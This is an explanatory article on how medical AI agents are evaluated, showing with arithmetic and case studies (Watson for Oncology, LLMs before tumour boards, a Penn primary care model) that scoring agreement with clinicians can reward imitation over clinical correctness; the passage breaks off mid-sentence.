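# Telling imitation of clinicians from clinical correctness when medical AI agents are evaluated

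## How medical AI agents are marked, and how copying can outscore being right

A medical AI agent is an AI system that gathers information about a patient and proposes or makes a series of clinical decisions. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools for searching a health record or ordering a test. Before such a system is used in patient care, developers and hospitals need to know whether it makes good decisions. The usual test is to run it on the records of past patients and compare its choices with an answer key, which medical papers call a reference standard or ground truth.

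The answer key is very often whatever the doctors did. The agent is then scored on concordance, the share of cases in which its answer agrees with that of a clinician or panel. Concordance is easy to compute and explain, but it doesn't separate two different abilities. Behavioural imitation means choosing what clinicians would typically choose in the same situation, whether or not it is best for the patient. Clinical correctness means choosing an action that serves the patient well, given what anyone could have known at the time. Both lead to the same answer when the doctors were right, but when the doctors were wrong, an agent that imitates them gains the mark and one that answers correctly loses it. How much this matters can partly be worked out with arithmetic, before looking at any particular test.

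### What an agent does during a stay

An image classifier turns one scan into one label, and a question-answering model turns one question into one reply. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that works inside a clinical workflow and adapts as information arrives. Its example is a patient who comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The history suggests which blood tests to order, their results guide the choice of scan, and the scan informs treatment. At each step the agent may ask another question, order a test, call a specialist, consult a guideline or start treatment, and each choice determines what it will know at the next step.

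To test an agent on past patients, researchers commonly replay a hospital record, stopping at checkpoints where the agent must decide using only the information available so far. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the first checkpoint at admission and another on each later day that brought new results, after those results and before the clinicians acted on that day. It withholds the clinicians' own assessments and plans throughout. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the time of an event from the time its result became available, since a blood sample taken at nine and reported at noon can't inform a decision at ten. Many such replays use MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database of hospital and intensive care records from Boston. Even with this careful timing, researchers still have to decide what counts as a good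 answer.

### The outcome under the option not taken

Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy, a culture or an operation, but they seldom have a comparable check for a treatment decision. If a doctor prescribes a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a sixty-year-old woman and she has no heart attack, nobody learns whether she would have had one without it. No record can contain her outcome without the drug, because it never happened. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, that this limits doctors as well as databases. Clinicians see only what followed the treatment they gave, which restricts how much any one of them can learn about treatment from practice alone.

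Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets the problem out in a form that makes the contrast with imitation plain. Let *x* stand for the patient's characteristics (age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking), *t* for the treatment, and *u* for how well the patient fares by her own values, side effects included. The quantity a doctor needs is P(*u* | do(*t*), *x*), the probability of each result if someone sets the treatment to *t* for a patient like this. The "do" matters. Without it, the expression would describe patients who happened to receive *t*, and they may have been sicker or healthier to begin with. A treatment rule, or policy π, solves the treatment problem if it makes the expected utility as large as possible:

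π\* = the π that maximises E[U(T, X)]

Imitation solves a different problem. It starts from π₀, the policy that clinicians followed, and looks for the policy closest to it, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

π̂ = the π that minimises KL(π, π₀)

The second formula does not include the patient's utility U. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol level alone. A system that copied this community perfectly would score 100% on concordance with the local records without taking any account of heart attacks, or even of whether cholesterol fell afterwards.

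Imitation still has value. Anyone who copies doctors who follow trial evidence indirectly follows that evidence too, and Weisenthal grants that departing from standard practice can cause problems. Another formula in the same paper maximises utility minus a penalty for distance from what other clinicians do. A doctor deciding how much weight to give prevailing practice against her own judgement is in effect choosing the size of that penalty.

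Since nobody can look up the missing outcome, every test of treatment decisions puts something in its place. The main candidates for the answer key are:

- recorded actions, meaning the orders, drugs, procedures and other steps that the treating clinicians took and the health record logged;
- hindsight review, in which experts judge a past decision knowing what happened to the patient afterwards;
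- panels of clinicians who answer the same case or mark the agent's answer;
- guidelines from professional and public bodies;
- confirmed diagnoses, which suit questions about what the patient had better than questions about what to do;
- outcomes, such as survival, from old records or from a trial.

Most clinical evaluations of LLMs that involve treatment planning take their ground truth from guidelines or human opinion. Kaul and Khurshid found this in 702 (88.9%) of the 789 such studies in a systematic review of 4,609 evaluations. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks with real outcomes in the answer key.

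The choice among these keys can change the marks a great deal. Large studies cited by Kaul and Khurshid put clinicians' adherence to guidelines at around 55 to 60%. A system that followed guidelines to the letter would do poorly against recorded actions, a faithful copy of the clinicians would do poorly against guidelines, and neither score would show which system served patients better. In a published case report they discuss, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet and low potassium. One of her heart drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening the low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines and similar documents, proposed a "guideline-directed" plan that raised the furosemide. One case report proves little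 about guidelines in general, but doctors fairly often mistake one drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe a second drug to treat it, and guidelines do not usually cover that history.

### Three meanings of "right"

Calling a clinical choice right may mean that it was what the doctors did, that it was the best choice on the evidence then available, or that it turned out best. A choice can be right in one sense and wrong in another, as in this invented case. A man arrives breathless after a long flight, with a racing heart and a swollen calf. The signs point to a clot in the lung, and the usual response is to start a blood thinner while waiting for the scan. The doctor on duty attributes the breathlessness to anxiety and gives nothing. But the man also has an undiagnosed stomach ulcer that would have bled badly on a blood thinner, and the clot is small and dissolves by itself.

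An agent that recommends the blood thinner disagrees with the record and with what, in hindsight, would have been best. Yet it gave the only advice that the evidence available at the time supported. Clinical correctness means being right in this sense. Weisenthal's first formula uses the same sense, since it maximises an expected value for patients with characteristics *x* and does not reward lucky outcomes.

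What doctors did and what turned out best both carry information about correctness, because doctors usually have reasons for their orders and, over many patients, better decisions tend to produce better outcomes. But both are flawed as answer keys. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *RealICU* that keys made of recorded actions reward behavioural imitation over clinical correctness. A reviewer who knows how the case ended can see risks that the treating doctors missed, but may also blame them for missing what they could not have seen. Chen and colleagues name this hindsight bias as a danger in their own method, and instruct their marker to judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint.

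### A thousand decisions

Suppose clinicians made 1,000 decisions, each with exactly one right action, and took the right action in 900. An answer key made from their recorded actions is then wrong in 100 cases. Model A copies the clinicians, matching the recorded action 95% of the time, whether or not that action was right. Model B takes the right action 95% of the time, whatever the clinicians did.

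Model A agrees with the key in 950 decisions. It is right in 855 of the 900 decisions that the clinicians got right, and it repeats 95 of their 100 mistakes. In the other 5 cases it chooses a different action, which may or may not be right, so it is right in 855 to 860 decisions overall. Model B is right in 950 decisions, but the clinicians erred in 95 of those, so its answers there count as wrong against the key. It agrees with the key in the remaining 855, plus up to 5 more in which it makes the same mistake as the clinicians.

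| | Agrees with the recorded action | Takes the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, the copier | 95% | about 85.5% |
| Model B, the better decider | about 85.5% | 95% |
| A model that is always right | 90% | 100% |

Ranking the models by agreement with clinicians puts Model A more than nine points ahead, although patients would be better off with Model B by the same margin. Even a model that made no errors would rank below Model A, which copies clinicians.

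The damage has a ceiling, as long as each decision has one right action. Write M for the model's action, K for the key's and R for the right one. Wherever K = R, matching the key and being right are the same event. The two scores can differ only on decisions where K ≠ R, and so

|P(M = K) − P(M = R)| ≤ P(K ≠ R).

A model's agreement with the key and its correctness differ by at most the key's error rate, which is 10 points here. A model that copies the key perfectly has 100% agreement and 90% correctness, while a model that is always correct has 90% agreement. Because the key's errors can raise one model's agreement 10 points above its correctness and lower another's by 10, only an agreement lead of more than 20 points guarantees that the leader is also correct more often.

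Tests that use recorded actions can rank models in the wrong order even when the models face the same fixed cases, as with models A and B. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a common defence of such tests in *ClinEnv*, a benchmark that scores agents against the care recorded for each admission. They acknowledge that they measure concordance and that a reasonable alternative may count as a miss, but say this does not affect how models compare on the same cases. That defence holds if faults in the answer key lower every model's score by about the same amount, which is unlikely when some models copy clinicians more closely than others.

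Whether a reversal happens in practice depends on the kind of mistakes in the answer key. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, the perfect classifier still has the highest measured accuracy, provided the labels are right more often than they are wrong in any one way. Such mistakes leave no pattern in the case for a model to learn, but habitual mistakes do. If a department tends to give needless antibiotics to older smokers with viral coughs, a model can predict that mistake from age and smoking history, and a model trained on the department's records will learn to repeat it. Model A's 95% is possible only because the clinicians' errors in the example are predictable in this way.

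Statisticians have found the same effect when comparing diagnostic tests. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a faulty reference can make a test's measured accuracy too high or too low, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not, as with Model A and Model B. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three correction formulas, but they require the reference's error rates to be known. They also assume that, among patients with the same true condition, the reference's errors are independent of the new test's, which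 does not hold for a model trained to copy the reference.

### When several actions are acceptable

Clinical decisions often have more than one good answer. Two antibiotics may cover the same infection equally well, and two doctors may reasonably order the same two tests in different sequences. Suppose that each of the 1,000 decisions has three equally good actions and that clinicians always choose one of them. Model C also chooses one of the three, but at random. It matches the clinicians' record in about 333 decisions, so it scores about 33% even though all its choices are right and the record contains no errors.

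When a case has more than one acceptable action, a model can differ from a good recorded action and still be right. Agreement can exceed correctness by at most the answer key's error rate, because a model that matches an acceptable recorded action has also chosen acceptably. The error rate does not limit how far correctness can exceed agreement. If the key is wrong 10% of the time, a model with 70% agreement could be correct anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time.

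Errors in the key therefore raise the score of a model that copies them, while missing alternatives lower the score of a model that independently reaches a sound answer the key omits. These effects need not cancel, and the score alone doesn't show the size of either. In a ranking, both can favour the copier. For example, a rival to Model C that had learned which of the three antibiotics this hospital prefers would approach 100% agreement, but its patients would do no better than Model C's.

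Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that clinical trajectories rarely have a single ground truth and that benchmarks should define acceptable ranges of practice, drawn from expert consensus, guidelines, simulated encounters and, where appropriate, observed care. Under this approach, Model C would no longer be unfairly marked down. But someone would have to decide how wide each range should be. A range that is too wide lets poor choices through, while one that is too narrow again penalizes acceptable ones. An error that most experts share would also pass as acceptable practice. A more modest remedy is to claim less for the scores. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, accepts agreement with experts' reading of an X-ray as an adequate measure when researchers report it as concordance, but objects to calling the same number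 detection of disease.

### Leaving the recorded path

So far each decision has stood alone, but during a hospital stay each treatment changes the patient's condition at the next decision. For example, at 10 a.m. clinicians give two litres of fluid to a woman with a severe infection and low blood pressure. The agent would have given less fluid and started a drug that narrows the blood vessels. By 2 p.m. the record shows fluid on her lungs and a diuretic given to remove it. The agent must now recommend a treatment for her, although she might never have needed a diuretic under its own plan. As before, the outcome of the option not taken is unknown, and the number of possible courses grows with each decision. With two options at each of ten decisions, there are 1,024 possible courses of treatment, and the record contains only one.

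A model that makes good decisions can depart from the recorded treatment sooner than one that copies clinicians. If matches at successive decisions were independent, Model A, which agrees with clinicians 95% of the time, would still be following the recorded treatment after ten decisions in about 60% of stays. Model B, the better model, agrees 85.5% of the time and would still be following it in about 21%. In most stays, then, the later part of the record describes a patient who was treated differently from how Model B would have treated them.

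The simplest response is to continue the replay anyway. Chen and colleagues replay each record as it happened, so a test nobody performed never returns a result. They judge decisions by what was knowable at the checkpoint and don't consider other courses the care might have taken. The laboratory in Lu and colleagues' environment likewise returns nothing for tests that are not on record. An agent that asks for a better test than the doctors ordered must then decide without the result. The agent's early mistakes also don't affect the patient. If it omits an urgent antibiotic on Monday, the patient it sees on Tuesday has still received the drug, because the clinicians gave it. This kind of replay can therefore be used to mark single decisions from a given starting point, but not a plan.

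In one part of their benchmark, Ding and colleagues let the agent act. Their environment checks each action against hidden steps and prerequisites built from recorded hospital care, and releases new evidence when the action meets the conditions. Only 11.46% of executed actions advanced one of these reference steps. Poor decisions probably explain much of this low rate, since three physicians beat the average model by 19.22 percentage points in choosing next actions on a separate task with fixed checkpoints, measured against the same kind of clinician-approved key. But an action can be medically sensible without matching any step in the recorded care, and the 11.46% figure does not separate such actions from useless ones.

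No real patient can be re-examined, so several benchmarks use a model to simulate the results of tests that nobody ran, as Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) explain in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* A more ambitious simulator, often called a world model, would generate the patient's whole course under the agent's choices. Its weak point is predicting the effect of an intervention, which Weisenthal's "do" denotes. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), a report on a model that predicts sequences of medical events, warns that predicting what followed documented treatment changes is not the same as estimating the effect of changing care. Patients whose doctors stopped a drug differ from patients whose doctors continued it, so a model can forecast both groups well without correctly estimating the effect of stopping the drug. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) finds that the field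 lacks benchmarks for counterfactual and planning claims, and that joining an agent to a world model compounds the errors of both.

Off-policy evaluation uses real outcomes from old records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment rule from the one their doctors followed. It assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the doctors' treatment choices and the patients' outcomes, which the records alone cannot confirm.

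## Cancer treatment advice compared with tumour boards

Many hospitals bring cancer cases to a tumour board, also called a multidisciplinary team (MDT), where oncologists, surgeons, radiologists and pathologists discuss each patient and agree on a treatment plan. Long before language models arrived, developers who wanted to show that their software gave good advice could run it on the same cases and count how often it agreed with the board. A board pools more expertise than any single doctor, its plan is already on file, and developers don't have to wait years to see which patients survive. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a systematic review of 29 studies, cites evidence that board review is associated with better adherence to guidelines and better survival.

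### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, which IBM built with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, has the longest published record of comparison with tumour boards. Staff entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT found that this advice was based exclusively on training by human overseers, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Watson therefore largely reproduced one hospital's judgement, and its agreement with a board in Bengaluru or Shanghai partly measured how closely practice there resembled practice at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

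An early prominent result came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, where a board of 12 to 15 specialists met weekly. IBM reported in 2016 that Watson's advice on past breast cancer cases matched 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then reviewed the disputed cases again, blinded and with newer evidence, and agreement rose to 90%, which IBM called "compelling". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) put the final figure at 93% of 638 cancers. The second review was reasonable, because Watson drew on guidelines and drugs that the board could not have used in 2014. But the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the rate was almost certain to rise. Cases where Watson and the board had first agreed still counted as agreement, even if newer evidence would have changed the board's mind.

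IBM (2017) reported at a large cancer conference the next year that agreement at Manipal was 96% for lung cancer, 81% for colon cancer and 93% for rectal cancer. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* gave the company's view that the software would add little value if it always agreed with doctors.

Most studies used a generous scoring rule, counting a case as concordant if the board's treatment appeared anywhere under Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled seven studies with complete data on 1,738 cases. Agreement was 84.1% under this rule, but the board's choice was in the "recommended" category in only 55.2% of cases. The rule avoids penalising a choice between equally good regimens, but it favours software that lists many options.

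Agreement rates elsewhere were often much lower. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 Watson studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* and found agreement from 23.2% to 95.8%. The table shows some of their figures beside Manipal's, all measuring agreement with tumour boards.

| Cancer | Where | Patients | Agreement |
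|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Manipal, India | 638 | 93% |
| Breast, treatment after surgery | China | 200 | 77% |
| Breast, metastatic | China, same study | 102 | 27.5% |
| Lung | Manipal, India | 112 | 96.4% |
| Lung | China | 149 | 65.8% |
| Colorectal | Shanghai, China | 250 | 91% |
| Colorectal | South Korea | 656 | 65.8% |
| Stomach | South Korea | 322 | 87% |
| Stomach | Qingdao, China | 235 | 54.5% |

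Agreement rates could differ just as widely between cancers within a single hospital. At one Chinese cancer centre, *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer, slightly above 80% for lung and breast, 64% for colon and 12% for stomach.

### Why the rates differed

Much of the variation in agreement came from differences in the drugs doctors could or did use. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) traced 55 of 107 disagreements in Qingdao to one chemotherapy combination, S-1 plus oxaliplatin (SOX). Chinese practice in stomach cancer followed Japanese guidelines more than American ones, and Watson did not list SOX. If Watson had listed it, agreement would have been 77.9% instead of 54.5%, with the rest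 of its advice unchanged.

Insurance coverage also affected agreement. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean hospital where agreement between Watson and the tumour board on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurers began to pay for biologic drugs, a newer class of targeted treatment. The board started prescribing them, while Watson's recommendations still favoured the older chemotherapy. If the biologics were the better treatment all along, Watson's advice was equally poor in both periods, and its earlier score was higher only because insurers did not yet cover the drugs for the board's patients.

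In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, 40.5% of disagreements concerned a class of drugs that regulators had not yet approved in China. Advice to use these drugs is useless to a patient who cannot get them, even if it is medically sound. *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches* (Liang, Li and colleagues) reviewed 11 Chinese studies of Watson, nine of which gave reasons for disagreement. Of those nine, 77% cited restrictions on available drugs, 33% cited differences in treatment protocol, and 22% cited the preferences of doctors or patients, including cost.

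The agreement rate also depends on the mix of patients. At Manipal, agreement was generally lower for older patients and for those with stage I or IV disease. The Shanghai study excluded patients who refused standard guideline treatment, for whom disagreement would have been likely.

Some disagreements were probably Watson's mistakes. Wu and colleagues' review includes a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients in which clinicians attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson departing from the American guidelines it was supposed to follow. Fortune (2018) covered a STAT report on documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune noted that no patients were harmed. The concordance rate falls by the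 same amount whether Watson makes an unsafe recommendation or lacks a Japanese drug regimen.

Agreement can also rise because developers adjust the software to the board. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021) sent suggestions to IBM during their Shanghai study, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, and agreement then rose in most treatment groups. Some updates corrected real faults. An early version, for example, offered a drug after surgery that both Chinese and American guidelines advised against. Another update matched the hospital's own practice by limiting chemotherapy after surgery to patients under 80. Because the software was updated during the study, the later cases were not an independent test.

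*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a 2023 review, includes a breast cancer model trained directly on a tumour board's decisions. The model matched the board's chemotherapy decisions more closely than European or American guidelines did, as expected given its training.

### A blinded panel in Bangkok

*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) assessed clinicians' treatment choices as well as Watson's at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. It paired the treatment that each patient's clinicians had chosen with one that Watson recommended. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. Four of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing whether the clinicians or Watson had chosen each treatment.

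The panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs, only the clinicians' in 19, and both in 28. Watson's advice was therefore unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the clinicians' treatment in 47 (15%). In one rejected pair, both treatments for a stage III rectal cancer were out of date. If the identical pairs count as acceptable, Watson gave acceptable advice in 76% of pairs, although it matched the clinicians exactly in 53%.

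In this hospital, a system that copied the clinicians perfectly would have had 100% agreement but at most 85% acceptable treatments. A simple concordance study would also have penalised Watson for the 19 pairs where only its treatment was acceptable. The clinicians still did better than Watson overall, so the disagreements were informative. The panel applied a local standard, counting a treatment as acceptable if it complied with the hospital's own practice. The panel never saw the identical pairs, so any mistake that Watson and the clinicians shared went unnoticed.

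### Language models before the board

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report 62 to 76% agreement with conventional tumour boards. The individual studies are small. In one, ChatGPT-4 fully agreed with the board on 72% of 25 cancers of the larynx, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. A study of 103 kidney cancer cases found 62.1% agreement. The highest figure, 76.4%, comes from a study of 100 patients. That study's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, has the same digits (0.764), so one of the two figures may be an error.

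Agreement with the tumour board depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the options. In 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, ChatGPT agreed with the board in 70.4% of cases when the options were observation and two kinds of chemotherapy, and in 91.1% when the only question was whether to treat or observe. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) tested two small models on 17 patients during live board meetings. Gemma-3-12b matched the board on whether to aim for cure or palliation in 16 cases, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 10. They matched the board on first-line treatment in only 6 and 7 cases, respectively.

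When a tumour board chooses the same treatment for most patients, a model can often match its decisions without any clinical judgement. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), a study of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancers, found that several models agreed with the board about 60 to 70% of the time. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that answered "chemotherapy" for every patient would have scored 72%.

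Comparisons between models need similar care. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5, supplied with guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model run without them. The guidelines may explain the difference more than the models do. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026), the more cautious of two models agreed with the board less, but the agreement score does not show whether its caution was a fault.

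### When the board is wrong, and when it knows more

Liu and colleagues also warn that agreement with a tumour board does not make advice clinically correct, because boards differ from one another and may depart from the best care through lack of time, cognitive bias or institutional preference. They add that boards sometimes overrule advice that follows guidelines, for good reasons that nobody gave the AI.

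The colon cancer study offers some evidence that boards can be wrong. When its researchers showed the board ChatGPT's answers to the disputed cases, the board changed its recommendation in about half of them, or roughly 15% of all patients. Most changes were from observation to chemotherapy. If the board adopted ChatGPT's answer each time, agreement would have risen from 70% to about 85% without any change in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI had spotted undertreatment, but the board may just have been persuaded. In an American breast cancer study that Wu and colleagues include, novices' agreement with Watson rose from 62.5% to 87.9% once they had its advice, while breast cancer experts' agreement stayed at 80.8%.

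The board may also have facts that the AI lacks. Researchers usually give a model a structured summary, whereas board members may know the patient and can look up missing details. Liu and colleagues list other illnesses, earlier side effects and the patient's wishes among the reasons for overruling an AI. Dutch boards gave similar reasons for departing from the breast cancer advice of Oncoguide, a program that only applies guidelines. They cited particular features of the tumour in three cases, other illnesses in two and entry into a clinical trial in one.

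If a summary omits that an earlier course of chemotherapy badly damaged a patient's nerves, a model might recommend the same drug again. It would have reasoned soundly from what it was given, but its advice would still harm her. Its disagreement with the board would come from a fault in the input, and a hospital that used the model with the same summaries would have the same problem. To distinguish this from poor reasoning, researchers would have to give the model everything the board knew, or at least record why the board disagreed, as Liang and colleagues recommend.

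Missing facts cannot explain every difference between the AI's advice and the board's. Liu and colleagues report that in gynaecological cancers, AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the boards, which more often took quality of life into account. Which plan is right may depend on what the patient values, so the board's decision is a good standard for grading the AI only if the board asked her about her preferences.

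### What concordance is good for

Concordance studies cost little because they use case files and decisions that hospitals already hold. They also identify cases worth reviewing. In the head and neck study, one model flagged a follow-up examination that had not yet taken place, and the board improved its plan. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using AI as a second reader and returning cases to the board when the AI disagrees. This can catch mistakes made by either the board or the AI, but not mistakes they share.

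Very low agreement is also a useful warning. ChatGPT-3.5 reached only 16% agreement on ten breast cancer cases, most likely because its advice was poor. Watson's 12% agreement in stomach cancer may have had more to do with drugs and local practice, but a hospital would need to know that before using Watson.

### What happened to the patients

At least three Watson studies followed patients to compare survival between those whose treatment matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment did not. In Qingdao, the first group survived for an average of 30.0 months and the second for 16.4 months. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, the death rate was still about 63% lower in the first group, although the difference within stage IV was not statistically significant. The two Chinese colorectal studies, of 250 patients in Shanghai and 175 elsewhere, also found better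 survival when the board's decision matched Watson's advice.

These results are weak evidence that Watson's advice was better. In Qingdao, 92% of the discordant patients had stage III or IV cancer, against 79% of the concordant ones, and adjusting for stage may not remove every difference in how ill the two groups were. About half of the discordant patients received SOX, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective, so this choice of drug is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a year. Aikemu and colleagues think older age and more complex disease probably played a crucial role in Shanghai, and Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about the study of 175 patients.

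None of the three studies gave a comparable group of patients the alternative treatment that Watson recommended. For the newer language models, Liu and colleagues call for prospective studies that measure survival, side effects and quality of life.

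## A primary care model trained to copy clinicians

The tumour board studies used agreement with clinicians as a test, but Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) made it the training goal in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*. Their neural networks predict which diagnoses and orders clinicians would record at a visit, and the researchers propose offering those predictions to other clinicians as suggestions. They argue openly for copying clinicians, admit many of the risks, and had clinicians review the results without telling them who or what had produced them.

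### The records and the target

The data cover 707,598 office visits by 63,176 patients aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine, an American academic health system, between July 2015 and June 2023. For each visit, the model received the patient's diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs, use of services and clinical notes from the previous 12 months, plus the symptoms mentioned in the note from the visit itself. Software turned this into a list of 2,738 numbers. The target was a yes or no for each of 669 diagnosis categories and each of the 1,000 most frequent orders, mainly laboratory tests, scans and referrals, and one visit could have many diagnoses and orders.

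The researchers split the visits by date. They trained the model on visits up to June 2021, used the next year's visits for validation during development, and tested it on 104,799 visits in the year to June 2023. This resembles real use, where a model trained on past visits is applied to new ones. Many patients appear in both the training and test periods, but scores were only slightly lower for patients who were not in the training data. However, a split by date can't reveal errors that clinicians keep making. If clinicians overlooked depression in 2018 and still overlooked it in 2022, the test will count the model as correct when it overlooks depression too.

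### Learning what is usual

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of what experts did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded action as the correct answer for that situation. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally. Training usually adjusts the model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

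Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data and clinicians ordered a thyroid test for 70 of them. If the model gives the order a probability *p*, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to all 100 decisions is

70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* = 0.7. Whether the 70 patients needed the test appears nowhere in the expression. If all 70 tests were a waste, the best imitator still predicts 70%.

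The same thing happens with missed diagnoses, and turning probabilities into suggestions can make it worse. If 100 similar patients all have depression but their clinicians recorded it in only 20, a model that imitates them perfectly gives each patient a 20% probability of depression. If the software then lists only diagnoses above 25%, one of two cut-offs that Streiffer and colleagues used in scoring, it misses depression in all 100 patients, including the 20 whose clinicians recorded it.

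A model that makes few errors in copying individual decisions can still fail at a task that requires a series of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers how robots learn from demonstrations, explains that this can happen to robots because a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can put a robot in a situation that no demonstration covered. The Penn model avoids this problem because it predicts single visits, but an agent trained in the same way to manage a whole hospital stay would face it.

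### Common and rare conditions

Streiffer and colleagues report a c-statistic and an F1 score, among other scores. The c-statistic is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a visit where clinicians recorded the item than to one where they did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The F1 score, calculated here at the 25% cut-off, combines the share of the model's suggestions that were on record with the share of recorded items that it suggested. Both scores depend heavily on how much weight rare items receive.

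| | Diagnoses | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic, common items count more | 0.995 | 0.812 |
| c-statistic, all items count equally | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| F1, common items count more | 0.904 | 0.305 |
| F1, all items count equally | 0.384 | 0.029 |

Clinicians recorded high blood pressure at about half of all visits, while most diagnoses and orders appeared fewer than 25 times in the test year. The model predicted the ten most common diagnoses almost perfectly. These include diabetes, chronic kidney disease and osteoporosis, and most are long-term conditions. A patient who had diabetes last year, for example, still has it. When the researchers removed past diagnoses from the input, the equally weighted c-statistic for diagnoses fell from 0.896 to 0.651. Removing other kinds of input made only a modest difference. Much of the model's success therefore seems to come from carrying old diagnoses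 forward, which is useful for record-keeping but is a different skill from working out the cause of a new symptom such as breathlessness.

Orders depend more on what is new at the visit and on local custom. The order list has separate labels for two kinds of thyroid test and two kinds of blood count, and Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between equivalent tests can look like disagreement. The average for orders is also low partly because clinicians never placed 130 of the 1,000 orders in the test year, and the researchers gave each of these a c-statistic of 0.5. Without those 130 orders, the equally weighted average would be about 0.83.

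### The case for copying

Streiffer and colleagues have good reasons for training their model to copy clinicians. An expert panel could not determine the true diagnosis for hundreds of thousands of visits at a reasonable cost, and in primary care there is often no definitive diagnosis to find. A clinician may treat a cough, ask the patient to return if it persists and never learn the cause. Giving such a visit a single correct label would add false certainty, whereas a model that predicts what clinicians do can divide its probability among several reasonable answers. This approach also covers hundreds of conditions at once, while most diagnostic software handles one disease. The researchers also cite evidence that most diagnostic errors involve overlooked common diseases, and their model performs best on common diseases.

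They present the output as a norm, not as the truth. It shows what a clinician's colleagues tend to record for similar patients. A probability of 20% for depression therefore means that clinicians record it in about one in five such patients, though the share who have it may be much higher.

There is also evidence that a model copying an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists have long fitted simple equations to one expert's judgements and then compared the equation with the expert. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled such studies and found that the equations were more accurate on average, though results varied widely. In the medical tasks with expert judges, the equation did better in 8 of 13 comparisons. The gain comes from consistency. A tired doctor may weigh the same symptoms differently on Friday than on Monday, while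 the equation applies her usual weights every time, including any that are habitually wrong.

### Eleven clinicians and one vote

The more ambitious claim is that a model trained on many clinicians captures their collective intelligence and can outperform the individuals. The arithmetic behind it goes back to the eighteenth century and is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 11 clinicians independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

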